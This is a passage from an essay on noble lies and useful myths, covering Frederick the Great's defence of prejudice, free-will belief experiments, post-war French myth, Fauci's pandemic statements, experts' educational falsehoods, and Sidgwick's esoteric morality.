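Frédéric de Castillon won the half of the prize for answering yes. He wanted to protect religion, and doubted that reason was within everyone's reach or made people happier. King Frederick held a similar position, which he had set out in his letters to d'Alembert and in a published attack on *Essai sur les préjugés* (1770), an anonymous book, probably by the baron d'Holbach, which held that rulers and subjects both need the truth. Frederick argued that human beings crave the marvellous. In a passage quoted by Treuherz in *Useful Lies*, he claimed that if a state destroyed every prejudice, new ones would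 spring up within thirty years. He also thought that anyone who has to lead a great crowd towards one goal must sometimes use illusions. The Roman general Scipio, for example, won his soldiers' confidence by pretending to consort with a nymph. Frederick also asked what anyone would gain by undeceiving a man whose illusions make him happy.

D'Alembert had a good answer to the claim about human nature. He argued that people learn superstition in childhood, so by the time they encounter reason, "the place is taken". Nobody, he said, had ever offered a crowd both together to see which it would choose. He still wanted philosophers to reveal truths gradually, and compared a prudent one to a man with a fistful of truths who opens his fingers one by one.

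Frederick wrote that on the first day of the world he would not deceive anybody, because there would be no errors yet and nobody should introduce them. This conceded more than he seems to have noticed, because it meant he was defending old errors more than new ones.

The comte de Mirabeau complained that the Academy had ruled like a congregation of Capuchin friars. Condorcet wrote his own essay arguing for the negative, but it came out only in 1790. Lim notes that Jacques-Pierre Brissot thought the question too vague to be a serious philosophical one. He was right, because the answer depends on the particular error, who benefits from it, and what people would otherwise believe.

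### The argument for a useful myth

A defender of a particular myth can meet Brissot's complaint by setting out the case in four premises:

1. People behave better if they believe some claim, P.
2. P is false, or nobody has good grounds for believing it.
3. No true belief would do as well.
4. Those who know better can keep the deception up.

The conclusion is that people who know P is false should teach it anyway, or at least not challenge it. Experts can use the same argument to justify telling the public falsehoods about technical matters. Even if all four premises are true, the defender must still show that the better behaviour outweighs the wrong done to the people deceived and to anyone the myth harms.

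Anyone who publicly defends a myth in this way has to say that it is false, which makes the deception harder to keep up. Diderot mocked Frederick for something similar in a reply unpublished until 1937, writing that the king had taken up his pen on behalf of the truth to say that truth was not made for mankind. A defender can avoid this problem by arguing only in private, as Henry Sidgwick thought believers in certain moral views might have to.

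People rarely argue for the third premise, that no true belief would do as well. Lindsay, who taught political philosophy, accepts Hallowell's account of the myth and says that few people would disagree with its three lessons. He thinks the lie is necessary because it is hard to get people to believe these lessons. But if the lessons are true, rulers can teach them directly, with reasons. They could also tell citizens the true reason why certain people rule, which is that the city watches them from childhood and tests their memory, endurance and composure. Citizens who were told this might ask to see the test results.

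Lindsay's modern example is the belief that American judges only find the law and never make it. He suspects that this belief makes people more willing to accept controversial rulings. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira (2011) tested a similar idea with a nationally representative survey in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?* They found that Americans largely understood that justices use their own discretion and values, but still regarded the court as legitimate because they thought the justices did so sincerely and on principle. Here a more accurate belief seems to sustain public support without the myth, and it also allows the public to withdraw that support if the justices stop deserving it.

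### Belief in free will

Psychologists can test the first premise, that people behave better if they believe the myth. The best-studied example is belief in free will. Many people think that someone who did wrong could have done otherwise, even if everything leading up to the act had been the same. The philosopher Saul Smilansky, in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), argues that nobody has this kind of freedom and that it is fortunate people believe they do. He fears that without the belief, wrongdoers would excuse themselves by saying they could not have helped it, people would care less about whether those they punish are innocent, and achievements would look like luck. Smilansky doesn't want a campaign of lies, because the illusion already exists, but he would leave it in place, as Frederick would have left old superstitions.

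Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, seemed to confirm that people behave worse when their belief in free will is weakened. They had 30 students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read that scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and the others read a passage that did not mention free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads. The researchers told them that, because of a computer fault, the answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it every time. Students who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

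Participants in Vohs and Schooler's first experiment could cheat simply by not pressing a key, so the pair ran a second in which cheating took more effort. In it, 122 students answered test questions for a dollar per correct answer. Some marked their own work, shredded their answer sheets and took their own pay. Of these, students who had first read statements denying free will paid themselves more than those who had read neutral statements or statements supporting free will.

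These results became famous, but other researchers have struggled to reproduce them. In a project published in 2015 to repeat 100 psychology studies, a team repeated the experiment with the sums on 58 people and found only a small, statistically insignificant difference. Thomas Nadelhoffer, Jason Shepard and colleagues ran five studies with about 2,500 people, using the same or very similar methods, and largely failed to reproduce the results (*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, 2020). They had trouble even with the first step, changing what people believed about free will.

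Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, then combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). Reading attacks on free will weakened people's belief in it slightly, by 0.29 standard deviations. But after correcting for small samples and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the team found little evidence that the weaker belief changed how people behaved.

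This removes the main experimental reason to think Smilansky right, so anyone who wants philosophers to keep quiet about free will on these grounds is now relying on a guess. It doesn't refute him, though, because a slight change of opinion after reading one page in a laboratory is very different from a society in which nobody has believed in free will for two generations.

The other premises are also doubtful here. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 59 per cent favoured compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If they are right, much of what people believe about free will is not an illusion. Smilansky accepts that compatibilism gives some real grounds for distinguishing the guilty from the innocent, but thinks these are not enough. Nobody has tested whether they would be enough for practical purposes.

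### When people find out

Frederick himself had once given a good reason to doubt that rulers can keep up a deception. In *Anti-Machiavel* (1740), written shortly before he became king, he argued that a prince's lies are useless because people compare what he does with what he says. He was thinking of promises and treaties. Myths about the distant past are safer than myths about recent events, which witnesses can contradict.

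France had such a myth after the Second World War. On the day Paris was liberated in 1944, Charles de Gaulle told the crowd that the city had freed itself with the support of all of France, and for decades the official account was that the French had been a nation of resisters. Many had collaborated, and French police had rounded up Jews for deportation. In 1969 the director Marcel Ophuls finished *The Sorrow and the Pity*, a documentary about one French city under the occupation. State television refused to show it, and the head of the network reportedly told a government committee that the film destroyed "myths that the people of France still need". French television did not show it until 1981. In 1995 President Jacques Chirac acknowledged that the French state had taken part in the deportations.

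France survived the myth's collapse without any obvious loss of unity, which suggests that the head of the network was wrong about what people still needed. Defenders of de Gaulle could reply that the myth mattered most in 1944, when the country might have slid into civil war, and had served its purpose by the time it collapsed. That may be true, but nobody had set a date for ending it, and people went on protecting it long after the danger had passed. Meanwhile, the families of the deported waited half a century for the state to admit what it had done to them.

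Exposure did far more damage to communist parties. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, denounced the cult of Stalin in a speech to a closed session of the party congress, and the text soon leaked. By the end of the year Hungarians had risen against their government, and over two years the British Communist Party lost about a quarter of its members. The speech was not the only cause, since Hungarians had other grievances and the Soviet invasion of Hungary drove many British members out. Still, the parties had asked people to trust them because their leaders understood history better than anyone else, and many members, unlike French citizens, had no other reason to stay loyal.

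This difference is a problem for the argument for useful myths. If a society has other reasons to hold together, it can survive learning that the myth is false, but it probably did not need the myth. If the myth is its only reason, as the third premise requires, the myth is as useful as its defenders claim, but exposing it will do the most harm.

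## Falsehoods that experts tell the public

On 8 March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who ran the US government's institute for infectious diseases, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that people had no reason to be walking around in masks. Less than four weeks later, the government advised Americans to cover their faces in public. When an interviewer asked Fauci in June why that advice had come so late, he said masks had been in short supply. Hot Air's *Fauci* (2020), a post on a conservative blog, quotes him as saying that officials had been thinking of the health care workers who were putting themselves in harm's way.

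Many people took this as an admission that Fauci had told a noble lie. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk responded that scientists "should refrain from telling noble lies; all lies, really". Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who later ran the vaccine centre at the Food and Drug Administration, wrote that public health experts must always and only tell the scientific truth. In *Educational Falsehoods*, the philosopher Lepoutre (2025) quotes both and disagrees with them. He too criticises what Fauci said about masks, but he thinks experts may sometimes deceive the public to help it understand something.

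### Whether Fauci lied

The answer depends on what Fauci believed in March 2020, and there is little evidence that he disbelieved his own advice. On 5 February he replied to a private email from Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, who had asked whether to take a mask on a trip. He told her that masks were mainly for infected people, that drugstore masks were not really effective at keeping out the virus, though they might stop large droplets, and that he didn't recommend one. He had no obvious reason to mislead her. The *Newsweek* article that Lepoutre cites to support the charge against Fauci is about this email.

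On *60 Minutes*, too, Fauci said that a mask might block a droplet, and he agreed that public buying could leave too few for the people who needed them. So he did mention the shortage at the time, but he may have hidden how much it influenced his advice. His phrase "no reason" was an exaggeration if he thought masks helped a little.

Fauci also said later that officials had learned how many people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Miller (2026), in *At every opportunity, Anthony Fauci hid the truth about COVID, masks*, an analysis on the Fox-owned site OutKick, objects that a newly released email shows he knew about such transmission in January 2020. But Fauci had said publicly that month that it was happening, though he doubted that it mattered much. He told reporters on 28 January that it had never driven an outbreak of a respiratory virus.

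Two weeks after that analysis, the same writer made almost the opposite charge. Miller (2026), in *Newly released texts confirm Anthony Fauci and other 'experts' always knew*, argues that officials knew mask mandates wouldn't work, because the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm had texted Fauci and others in late 2021 that cloth masks gave limited protection. If cloth masks do little, Fauci's original advice was closer to the truth than the advice that replaced it. A text from late 2021 also can't show what Fauci believed in 2020. According to Senator Rand Paul's office (2026), Fauci invoked his right not to incriminate himself 111 times before a Senate committee, which voted on 6 August 2026 to hold him in contempt.

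Fauci's statements about herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for a disease to fade away, are a clearer case, and the one Prasad was writing about. Early in the pandemic Fauci put the threshold at 60 to 70 per cent of the population, but by December 2020 he was saying 75 to 85. He told *The New York Times*, in an interview quoted by *Reason*, that he had changed the number partly because of new science and partly because of polls. When surveys found that 60 per cent or more of Americans would take a vaccine, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". Apparently, he had for a time been giving the public a lower figure than the one he believed.

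### How a falsehood might teach people something

Lepoutre defines a falsehood as a representation that scientists know to be inaccurate and use even though a more accurate one is readily available. Openly declared simplifications aren't dishonest, so to answer Prasad and Pamuk he has to defend falsehoods that the audience takes for the truth. He thinks scientists can use these to teach in three ways.

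Experts' falsehoods can simplify. A picture that shows the whole Earth in a single colour for each year's average temperature is wrong about regions that have cooled, but it makes the overall warming easy to see. Falsehoods can also exaggerate something so that people notice it, or make a strange thing familiar through a metaphor or a story with a few main characters. The greenhouse metaphor helps people understand that the atmosphere traps heat, but it leaves out the oceans and makes the warming seem faster than it is.

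Lepoutre's main example, the ozone hole, combines all three. In the 1980s scientists found that the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, had become very thin above Antarctica, though it had not disappeared. The title of one important paper included the word "hole" until a referee objected, and it was changed to "decrease". An early graph showed the decline accurately. NASA then published a satellite image that used a single colour for each wide range of measurements, which gave the thin area a sharp edge it didn't have. It looked like a hole in a shield, which anyone who had seen *Star Wars* could easily grasp. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the historian Sebastian Grevsmuhl thinks the idea of a hole played a key role in teaching the public about the danger.

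Lepoutre argues that this benefit doesn't depend on people knowing that the hole is a metaphor. Someone who takes it literally can still learn where the ozone is depleted and that people have lost some protection. He admits that this person's picture is less accurate than that of someone who knows about the thinning, so scientists must weigh what people learn against what they get wrong. He suggests asking how much each fact explains. The loss of ozone explains higher rates of skin cancer and damage to plankton, but the difference between a very thin layer and a hole explains hardly anything.

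This defends the use of the image well but does little to justify hiding its flaws. If people learn just as much when they know it is a metaphor, scientists lose nothing by telling them. The US Environmental Protection Agency now explains on its website that the ozone hole is not really a hole. Lepoutre concedes that the history is ambiguous, because atmospheric scientists often put "hole" in quotation marks, and it became less obvious to the public only later that the word was a metaphor. He has to imagine a case of deception, in which the public would ignore the danger unless it believed in a literal hole.

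### Panels that hide their disagreements

A scientific panel that hides a disagreement gives him a better case. Suppose most members of a climate panel expect the sea to rise by about the same amount, but one expects it to rise much more. She agrees to keep quiet, and the panel announces the others' estimate as its position. The announcement is literally true, so it is a palter rather than a lie, but the panel wants people to think its members agree more than they do.

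Here the audience has to believe the falsehood for it to work. Many people think disagreement among scientists is a sign of bad science. The philosopher Karen Kovaka suggests that schools encourage distrust of mainstream science by celebrating dissenters such as Galileo. People who heard about the panel's disagreement might wrongly conclude that the evidence for rising seas is weak. If the panel hides the disagreement, the public is wrong about how far the members agree but right about the evidence.

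Lepoutre builds on the philosopher Stephen John's 2018 paper on science communication, whose title includes the phrase "against transparency, openness, sincerity, and honesty". John argued that scientists talk to the public to inform it, and that a scientist who deceives people in a useful way may inform them better than one who is strictly honest. He also explained that a dissenter might keep quiet in good conscience because she can think a claim is mistaken and still recognise that it meets a high standard of evidence. Lepoutre thinks John left unclear how falsehoods teach people, when experts may use them, and whether they violate people's autonomy or democracy.

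Lepoutre would allow such deception only if people gain more understanding than they lose and honesty would not do as well. He thinks honesty is most likely to fail when the matter is complex, the public knows little about it, a decision is urgent, and influential people are deliberately spreading confusion. Climate change meets all four conditions, in his view. He also wants someone to check that panels don't abuse the practice.

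Even for climate change, there may be an honest alternative. Lepoutre cites a 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, which found that publicising disagreement between scientists consistently lowers trust, but that reporting a result as a range or a probability tends not to. So the panel could give a range wide enough to include the dissenter's estimate without publicising the disagreement. The UN's climate panel did something similar in 2007, when it projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century and stated that this left out any rapid changes in how ice sheets flow. Lepoutre's argument is stronger when scientists disagree about whether something is happening at all, because a range doesn't help then.

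Officials had an honest alternative in the mask case too. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks because they would not protect the general public, but in the same message he said that health care workers needed them, which made it easy to suspect that he was hiding something. He could have said that masks might help a little, but that hospitals were running out and people should leave medical masks for nurses. Nobody knows whether enough people would have listened. But officials could also have recommended cloth masks, which hospitals didn't need, and in April they did.

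### What the deceived person loses

Lepoutre lists three ways in which deception damages autonomy, and thinks the mask advice, which he takes to have been deliberately false, damaged it in all three. People had worse evidence to reason from. Those who mainly wanted to avoid infection were less able to choose the right way to do it. And officials used people to protect others without asking them.

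He thinks educational falsehoods do much better on two of these counts. Someone who learns that climate change is real can act on it, whether by driving less or by supporting large engineering projects, depending on what they value. Because the falsehood helps people pursue their own goals, the panel isn't treating them merely as tools. He concedes that the panel still bypasses people's judgement by presenting a falsehood as true. But he thinks people might agree to this in advance, as a patient might agree to hear something false from a doctor if it would lead to a better-informed decision.

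In experiments by Lupoli and his co-authors, people resented liars who had guessed what was good for them. A panel has to guess for millions of people at once, and it can easily be wrong about some of them. A citizen deciding whether to believe in climate change may be better off without the dissenter's estimate, but an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know that a competent scientist expects the water to rise much further. The panel cannot hide the estimate from the citizen without also hiding it from the engineer, unless it briefs engineers privately and relies on them to keep it secret.

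### Who decides that the public needs a falsehood

Lepoutre accepts that scientists make mistakes and that the public can't easily check on people who are deceiving it. He compares this to politicians debating behind closed doors so that they can change their minds freely, which many democratic theorists accept if there are safeguards. He suggests that panels could include people with diverse views, and that a committee of policy advisers or randomly chosen citizens could question a panel about its falsehoods and blow the whistle on bad ones.

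But politicians who meet in private only withhold their reasons, while a panel that stages a consensus also gives people a false belief. If the public knew that the committee's job was to approve useful falsehoods, people who distrust climate scientists could dismiss every real consensus as another approved falsehood. If its job were secret, nobody could hold the committee to account, and the practice could never pass Bok's test of open debate beforehand.

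Economists have already behaved as Lepoutre's conditions might permit. DeMartino (2020), in *Should Economists Deceive?*, describes how Dani Rodrik accused fellow economists of overstating the gains from trade deals and playing down who would lose from them. They discussed the weaknesses of their models openly in seminars but simplified in public, because they didn't want to give "ammunition to the barbarians", meaning protectionists.

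These economists could easily have believed that they met Lepoutre's conditions. Trade theory is complex, the public knew little about it, governments were negotiating the deals, and protectionists were spreading errors. Lepoutre could reply that the public lost more understanding than it gained, because workers didn't learn that they might lose their jobs. That seems right, but the economists evidently thought otherwise, and they decided what to say. They also had little reason to look for the workers who would have wanted to know.

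DeMartino points out that doctors once claimed a similar right to deceive patients for their own good. American courts and the patients' rights movement took that right away in the 1970s. He thinks economists have an even weaker case for deceiving the public, since a family doctor at least knows the patient.

### Denying a devaluation

Lying about a coming devaluation is easier to justify. If a finance minister admits that the currency will lose value on Saturday, people will rush to sell it on Friday, and speculators will profit at the central bank's expense. The devaluation also exposes the lie within a few days. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that a British chancellor need not answer questions about devaluation honestly. Bok agreed that the chancellor shouldn't reveal the plan, but thought he should refuse to comment rather than lie.

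Two British chancellors' experiences show the risks of denying a devaluation and of refusing to deny one. Stafford Cripps repeatedly denied in 1949 that he would devalue the pound, then devalued it that September. On 16 November 1967 an MP asked James Callaghan about rumours of a foreign loan to support the pound. Callaghan would neither confirm nor deny them, traders concluded that a devaluation was coming, and the Bank of England lost heavily the next day defending a rate that the government was about to abandon.

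Callaghan's refusal gave him away because chancellors usually issued a denial. A chancellor who had never commented on the exchange rate could safely have stayed silent, like the transplant doctors who never discuss potential donors. Routine denials can also keep the secret, since everyone knows a chancellor would issue one either way, but they give people a reason to doubt him on other subjects. So Bok's advice is better as a standing rule than as something to try in a crisis.

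Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, faced a harder problem in 2008, because a central banker's silence can also frighten investors. In May he spoke frankly about the trouble in mortgage lending. In June he said that the risk of a substantial downturn seemed to have diminished. In July he told Congress that the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which included Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, were "in no danger of failing". The government had to rescue both in September.

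DeMartino presumes that Bernanke deceived people to prevent a panic, but Bernanke might simply have been wrong. Transcripts of the Federal Reserve's private meetings, published in 2014, show that its officials badly underestimated the crisis. There is better evidence of his intentions after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Bernanke wrote in his 2015 memoir that he and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had agreed to be vague about whether they could have saved Lehman, because they feared that admitting they couldn't would damage confidence. He later wondered whether they should have been more open, since their vagueness encouraged people to believe that they could have saved the bank and had chosen not to.

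DeMartino thinks economists would forgive a central banker who falsely reassures markets but not one who invents data, and he can find no principle behind the distinction. Duck of Minerva's *The Noble Lie* (2020), a blog post, attributes it to vanity, since economists "see the wink" when Bernanke misleads the public but would themselves be fooled by faked data.

A better reason than vanity for telling the public a falsehood is that a reassurance can make itself true. If people believe that a sound bank is safe, they leave their money in it, which keeps it safe. Invented unemployment figures stay false however many people believe them, and they mislead everyone who uses them. Even for reassurances, this excuse is limited, because confidence can't replace capital that a company has already lost.

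### What happens to trust when people find out

Lepoutre doubts that educational falsehoods damage trust as much as other deceptions do. Someone who discovers that a friend lied to arrange a surprise party doesn't react like someone whose friend lied to steal their savings. He cites a 1997 study by Peters and colleagues, which found that people's trust in sources of information about environmental risks depends on whether the sources seem caring as well as honest. But he admits that opponents who are spreading confusion would probably expose the falsehood and then misrepresent the reasons for it.

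In experiments, people who told kind lies were trusted less to tell the truth but were still trusted to mean well. DeMartino warns against applying the second finding to economists, because participants in the laboratory could see that the liar meant well, while the public usually can't see an official's motives. Experts also need people to rely on what they say much more than they need to be thought kind.

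Lepoutre acknowledges that existing studies don't separate educational falsehoods from other kinds, or hostile settings from friendly ones. As indirect evidence, he points out that climate panels already hide disagreements, yet surveys find that trust in scientists, including climate scientists, remains high. But most of the people surveyed presumably don't know that the panels do this, so we can't infer from the surveys how they would react if they found out.

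Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues came closer to testing the drawbacks of honesty in a 2021 experiment with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read a frank account of a hypothetical Covid vaccine's downsides were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine and lowered their trust. The experiment compared ways of describing a vaccine and didn't test how people react to discovering a lie, but the result suggests that Fauci's caution about discouraging people had some basis. It also suggests that health officials who are candid about bad news gain trust they may need later.

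American opinion since the pandemic is harder to interpret. The share of adults who told the Pew Research Center that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023. Republicans accounted for much of the fall. Disputes about lockdowns, schools and vaccines all contributed, and nobody can say how much particular statements about masks or herd immunity did.

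Members of a profession can also lose trust in it. DeMartino interviewed economists who worked outside universities, and several described producing work they didn't believe. Some warned him never to trust a government economist. A former member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, who had once been an economic consultant himself, told him never to trust one. These are anecdotes from people who agreed to talk about ethics, but those people knew the work firsthand.

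When Senator Paul published 1,141 pages of Fauci's diary in July 2026, he claimed that it differed from Fauci's public statements. The virologist Felicia Goodrum offered a kinder explanation in NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026), saying that Fauci may have been less certain among colleagues than in front of a frightened public. The same diary entry could fit either account, and which one readers accept will depend largely on whether they already trust Fauci. The economist David Friedman worries about people who trust no expert source. He argues in *Fauci, Lying, Greyhound Racing, and Trump* that they might as well believe whatever they like, and that they are very much inclined to.

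## Moral theories that recommend their own concealment

Lepoutre's climate panel hides its members' disagreement. People who judge acts by their results may also have reason to hide a moral principle, even the one they judge by.

Act-utilitarianism shows how a moral theory can recommend its own concealment. According to this theory, an act is right if it leads to at least as much overall happiness as any alternative. Act-consequentialism is the broader view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative, whether or not happiness is the only good. Teaching people a moral theory also has results, so a utilitarian has to ask whether people would be happier if they believed in utilitarianism.

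Trying to maximise happiness at every turn might not make people happiest. Eggleston (2013) points out in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* that people who tried to do this would spend too long calculating, often predict badly and sometimes cheat. Someone might fudge a tax return to buy a huge television, reasoning that nobody would suffer and that the purchase would stimulate the economy. They would also miss out on friendships that depend on keeping one's word even when breaking it would do slightly more good. If people who simply believe that cheating is wrong would be happier, utilitarianism implies that people should believe that instead of utilitarianism.

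This is strange but not contradictory, since a theory can be true even if believing it does harm. A utilitarian can also recommend simple rules without concealing the theory, for example by telling everyone to keep their promises and explaining that this usually has the best results. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, calls such a theory indirect. A theory is esoteric only if it implies that some people ought not to believe it.

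### Sidgwick's doctrine of secrecy

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this implication in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. In the passage that Pomona College reprints as *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he considers whether some people's exceptional intellect or character may permit them to break ordinary moral rules. He thought that a community of enlightened utilitarians would accept such exceptions, but that announcing them in the community where a utilitarian actually lives might weaken ordinary morality more than it improved it. The utilitarian therefore has to consider who will hear his advice or see his example.

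Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do something, and to recommend it privately, when advocating it openly would be wrong. He also thought it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. On his view, an act that would be wrong in public may be right if it can be kept fairly secret, and someone who can expect perfect secrecy may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend to a single friend.

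Sidgwick knew that most people reject this, because they think secrecy can't make a bad act good. But he saw strong utilitarian reasons for them to keep thinking so. He therefore wrote that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", although he published this view himself. The philosopher Bernard Williams later remarked that Sidgwick had pursued these conclusions "with masochistic thoroughness".

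### The surgeon

Secrecy can change what consequentialism recommends, as a standard objection to the theory shows. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and the utilitarian Peter Singer discuss the objection in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010; Polish version *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, 2013), a defence of Sidgwick. In the example, a surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation that she is confident will succeed. Her patient happens to be the ideal donor for four other people in the hospital, who will soon die unless they receive a heart, a liver and two kidneys between them. If he died on the operating table, nobody would suspect anything.

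If the surgeon operates properly, her patient lives and four other people die. If she kills him, the four live, a net gain of three lives. But suppose that, if the killing came out, 300 people would die because they were afraid to go to hospital. The expected loss is then 300 multiplied by the chance of exposure, so the killing has better expected results only if that chance is below one in a hundred. A surgeon who took a one-in-a-hundred risk each time would probably be found out by her seventieth killing.

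A published rule allowing doctors to sometimes kill patients for the greater good would be worse still, since patients would know about it before anyone had died. It might also make doctors more arrogant. A consequentialist can therefore support an absolute ban and still think that one perfectly secret killing would be right, because the theory judges both by their results.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon in the story should kill her patient, but they say real surgeons never have such certainty, so it is probably best to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider such a killing. In their view, the killing seems unacceptable because it belongs to a rare class of acts that are right only in perfect secrecy. This explains why people should condemn the killing in public, but it leaves out the patient. Many people's first thought is that she has done something terrible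 to him, and that would be just as true if nobody found out.

### Government House and the publicity condition

In 1982 Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that teaches simple rules to the people it governs, and breaks them when it thinks this would be for the best. Like Plato's farmers, the people outside Government House can't contest the judgement that they are unfit to know more. Williams also argued that little would be left of utilitarianism if it required only that people think in whatever way has the best results, and nobody then thought as a utilitarian.

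Many philosophers would rule out theories that recommend their own concealment with a publicity condition, which requires that a moral rule or policy could be openly stated and defended to those it affects. Kant applied a version of this condition to politics in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that an act affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. A ruler who plans to break a treaty whenever it suits him fails this test, because nobody would sign a treaty with him if he announced his plan.

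In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would agree to live under, and he requires them to choose on the assumption that everyone will know the principles. Eggleston notes that this publicity requirement goes further than a ban on esoteric theories, since everybody might follow a principle without knowing that others follow it too. Bernard Gert defined morality as a public system, meaning that everyone judged by it understands what it forbids, requires and allows.

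For T. M. Scanlon, asking whether an act is wrong means asking whether one could justify it to others on grounds they couldn't reasonably reject. The surgeon could hardly justify the killing to her patient. Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. He thinks deceiving people about morality for their own good would be wrong even if it produced the most good.

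### The case for secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a definition can't settle the matter. Sidgwick thought ethics was about what an individual ought to do, and a person may have to decide whether to do something that will do the most good only if it stays secret. Even if morality is public by definition, this person still has to decide what to do. Their positive argument needs only the premises that an act is right if it has the best results and that some acts have the best results only in secret.

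Their example of such an act is much gentler than the surgeon's. A soldier who has deserted faces life in prison, and begs a general not to leave his two small children without a father. Only one or two people, whom the general trusts, know about the desertion. He sends the soldier to work behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If other fathers learned of this, they might desert too and weaken the army. Because they don't find out, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker.

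De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue that Hooker can't exclude secrecy altogether, because his code lets people break its other rules to prevent a disaster. Imagine an army that can defend its country only if its soldiers never leave their posts without orders. All the soldiers except one genius can follow only the simplest rules. The genius sees that his platoon's position is hopeless, and runs. When a television crew asks why he left, an honest answer would destroy the rule and perhaps the country, so Hooker's code would seem to require him to lie.

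De Lazari-Radek and Singer still think consequentialists should usually be open. People trust each other more when they share a moral code, children can't learn a code that adults keep secret, and most people don't want others to deceive them. The two philosophers also accept much of Williams's worry about power. Colonial officials who discussed policy only with each other and the imperial government found it easy to believe that whatever suited the empire was best for everyone. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer regard this as a danger of secrecy, to weigh against its benefits in each case.

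However, the same officials would do the weighing, and those who have persuaded themselves that their rule benefits everyone will also underestimate how far secrecy has misled them.

### Hooker's reply

Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, points out that act-consequentialists judge blame by its results, just as they judge acts. They may therefore have to say that someone did the right thing and that others should punish him for it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept something close to this. They think that if a justified breach of a rule becomes public by bad luck, the public should sometimes react with hostility so that people don't conclude that the rule no longer applies.

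*Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (Hooker 2016) starts from De Lazari-Radek and Singer's concession that nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules. People ordinarily think that blame is fitting only when someone has done wrong, and that it usually is fitting when someone has. So if the public rules determine when blame is fitting, they also determine what is wrong, and the surgeon did wrong no matter how well she kept her secret.

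Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) answer in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that ethics is about what people have decisive reason to do. Hooker objects that a person may have decisive reason to choose strawberry sorbet over toffee, although choosing toffee wouldn't be morally wrong. He seems right about the word "wrong", and his argument shows how far they have moved from what most people mean when they say that someone acted rightly. But it doesn't refute their argument, because the surgeon could agree that the killing would be wrong in Hooker's sense and still ask whether she should do it.

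Hooker also concedes that the case for a single code is weaker in a world of one genius and a million people who can follow only simple rules. His theory is for people who are broadly alike in intelligence, which describes the actual world better. Actual people who think they are exempt from the rules are seldom exceptionally intelligent.

### Cholbi's argument from burdens

Cholbi thinks that most objections to esoteric theories assume something a consequentialist would deny, such as that deception is always wrong. He wants an objection about evidence instead, and argues as follows:

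1. Any moral theory gives people benefits and burdens, and it is justified only if this distribution is.
2. People who bear a burden usually know best how heavy it is. Somebody without children, for example, can't fully know what it is like to be a parent.
3. Nobody can therefore justify the theory without consulting the people who would live under it.
4. The parts of a theory depend on each other, so if people reject its burdens, any part of it may need to change.
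5. People who have a say about the burdens should therefore have a say about the whole theory, which nobody can justify in secret.

Cholbi accepts that people can be wrong about their own burdens. Scrooge thinks ordinary decency is too demanding of him, and others can argue that he is mistaken, but they have to hear him out first.

The first three steps are persuasive, and they explain what Government House lacked. The fifth is weaker. A doctor needs patients to say how much a treatment hurts, but doesn't need their opinion on the drug's chemistry. Cholbi anticipates this objection and replies that theorists who trust people about their burdens can ignore their other moral judgements only by calling them unreasonable. Consequentialists like Sidgwick would do so for some of them. They could also collect people's testimony without explaining why.

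Eggleston objects that a publicity requirement would rule out nearly every moral theory. Most theories require people to prevent disasters, and the only way to prevent one could be for some people to stop believing the theory. Cholbi replies that people who all accept a theory could agree that some of them will stop reasoning by it in an emergency, much as a constitution may let a president suspend parts of it. This works for the people who made the agreement, but their grandchildren, who learned only the simpler rules, would be in the same position as the later generations in Plato's city.

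### Taking a defender of secrecy at his word

In his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer argued that well-off people have a duty to give far more to the poor than they do. When the economist Bryan Caplan debated him decades later, Singer recommended giving about 10 per cent of one's income and seemed to have dropped his earlier view. Caplan first guessed on his blog, Bet On It, that this was a noble lie, told because utilitarianism's real demands put people off. After reading the 2010 paper, he called it "all but certain" that Singer was feigning moderation.

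Suppose that 100 people earn $50,000 each. If campaigners ask them for everything they can spare, two might give $30,000 each and the others nothing, which raises $60,000. If campaigners ask for 10 per cent, 30 people might give $5,000 each, which raises $150,000. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that if people respond this way, consequentialists should publicly ask for 10 per cent, but give more themselves and privately tell the few who could meet the higher standard to do so too.

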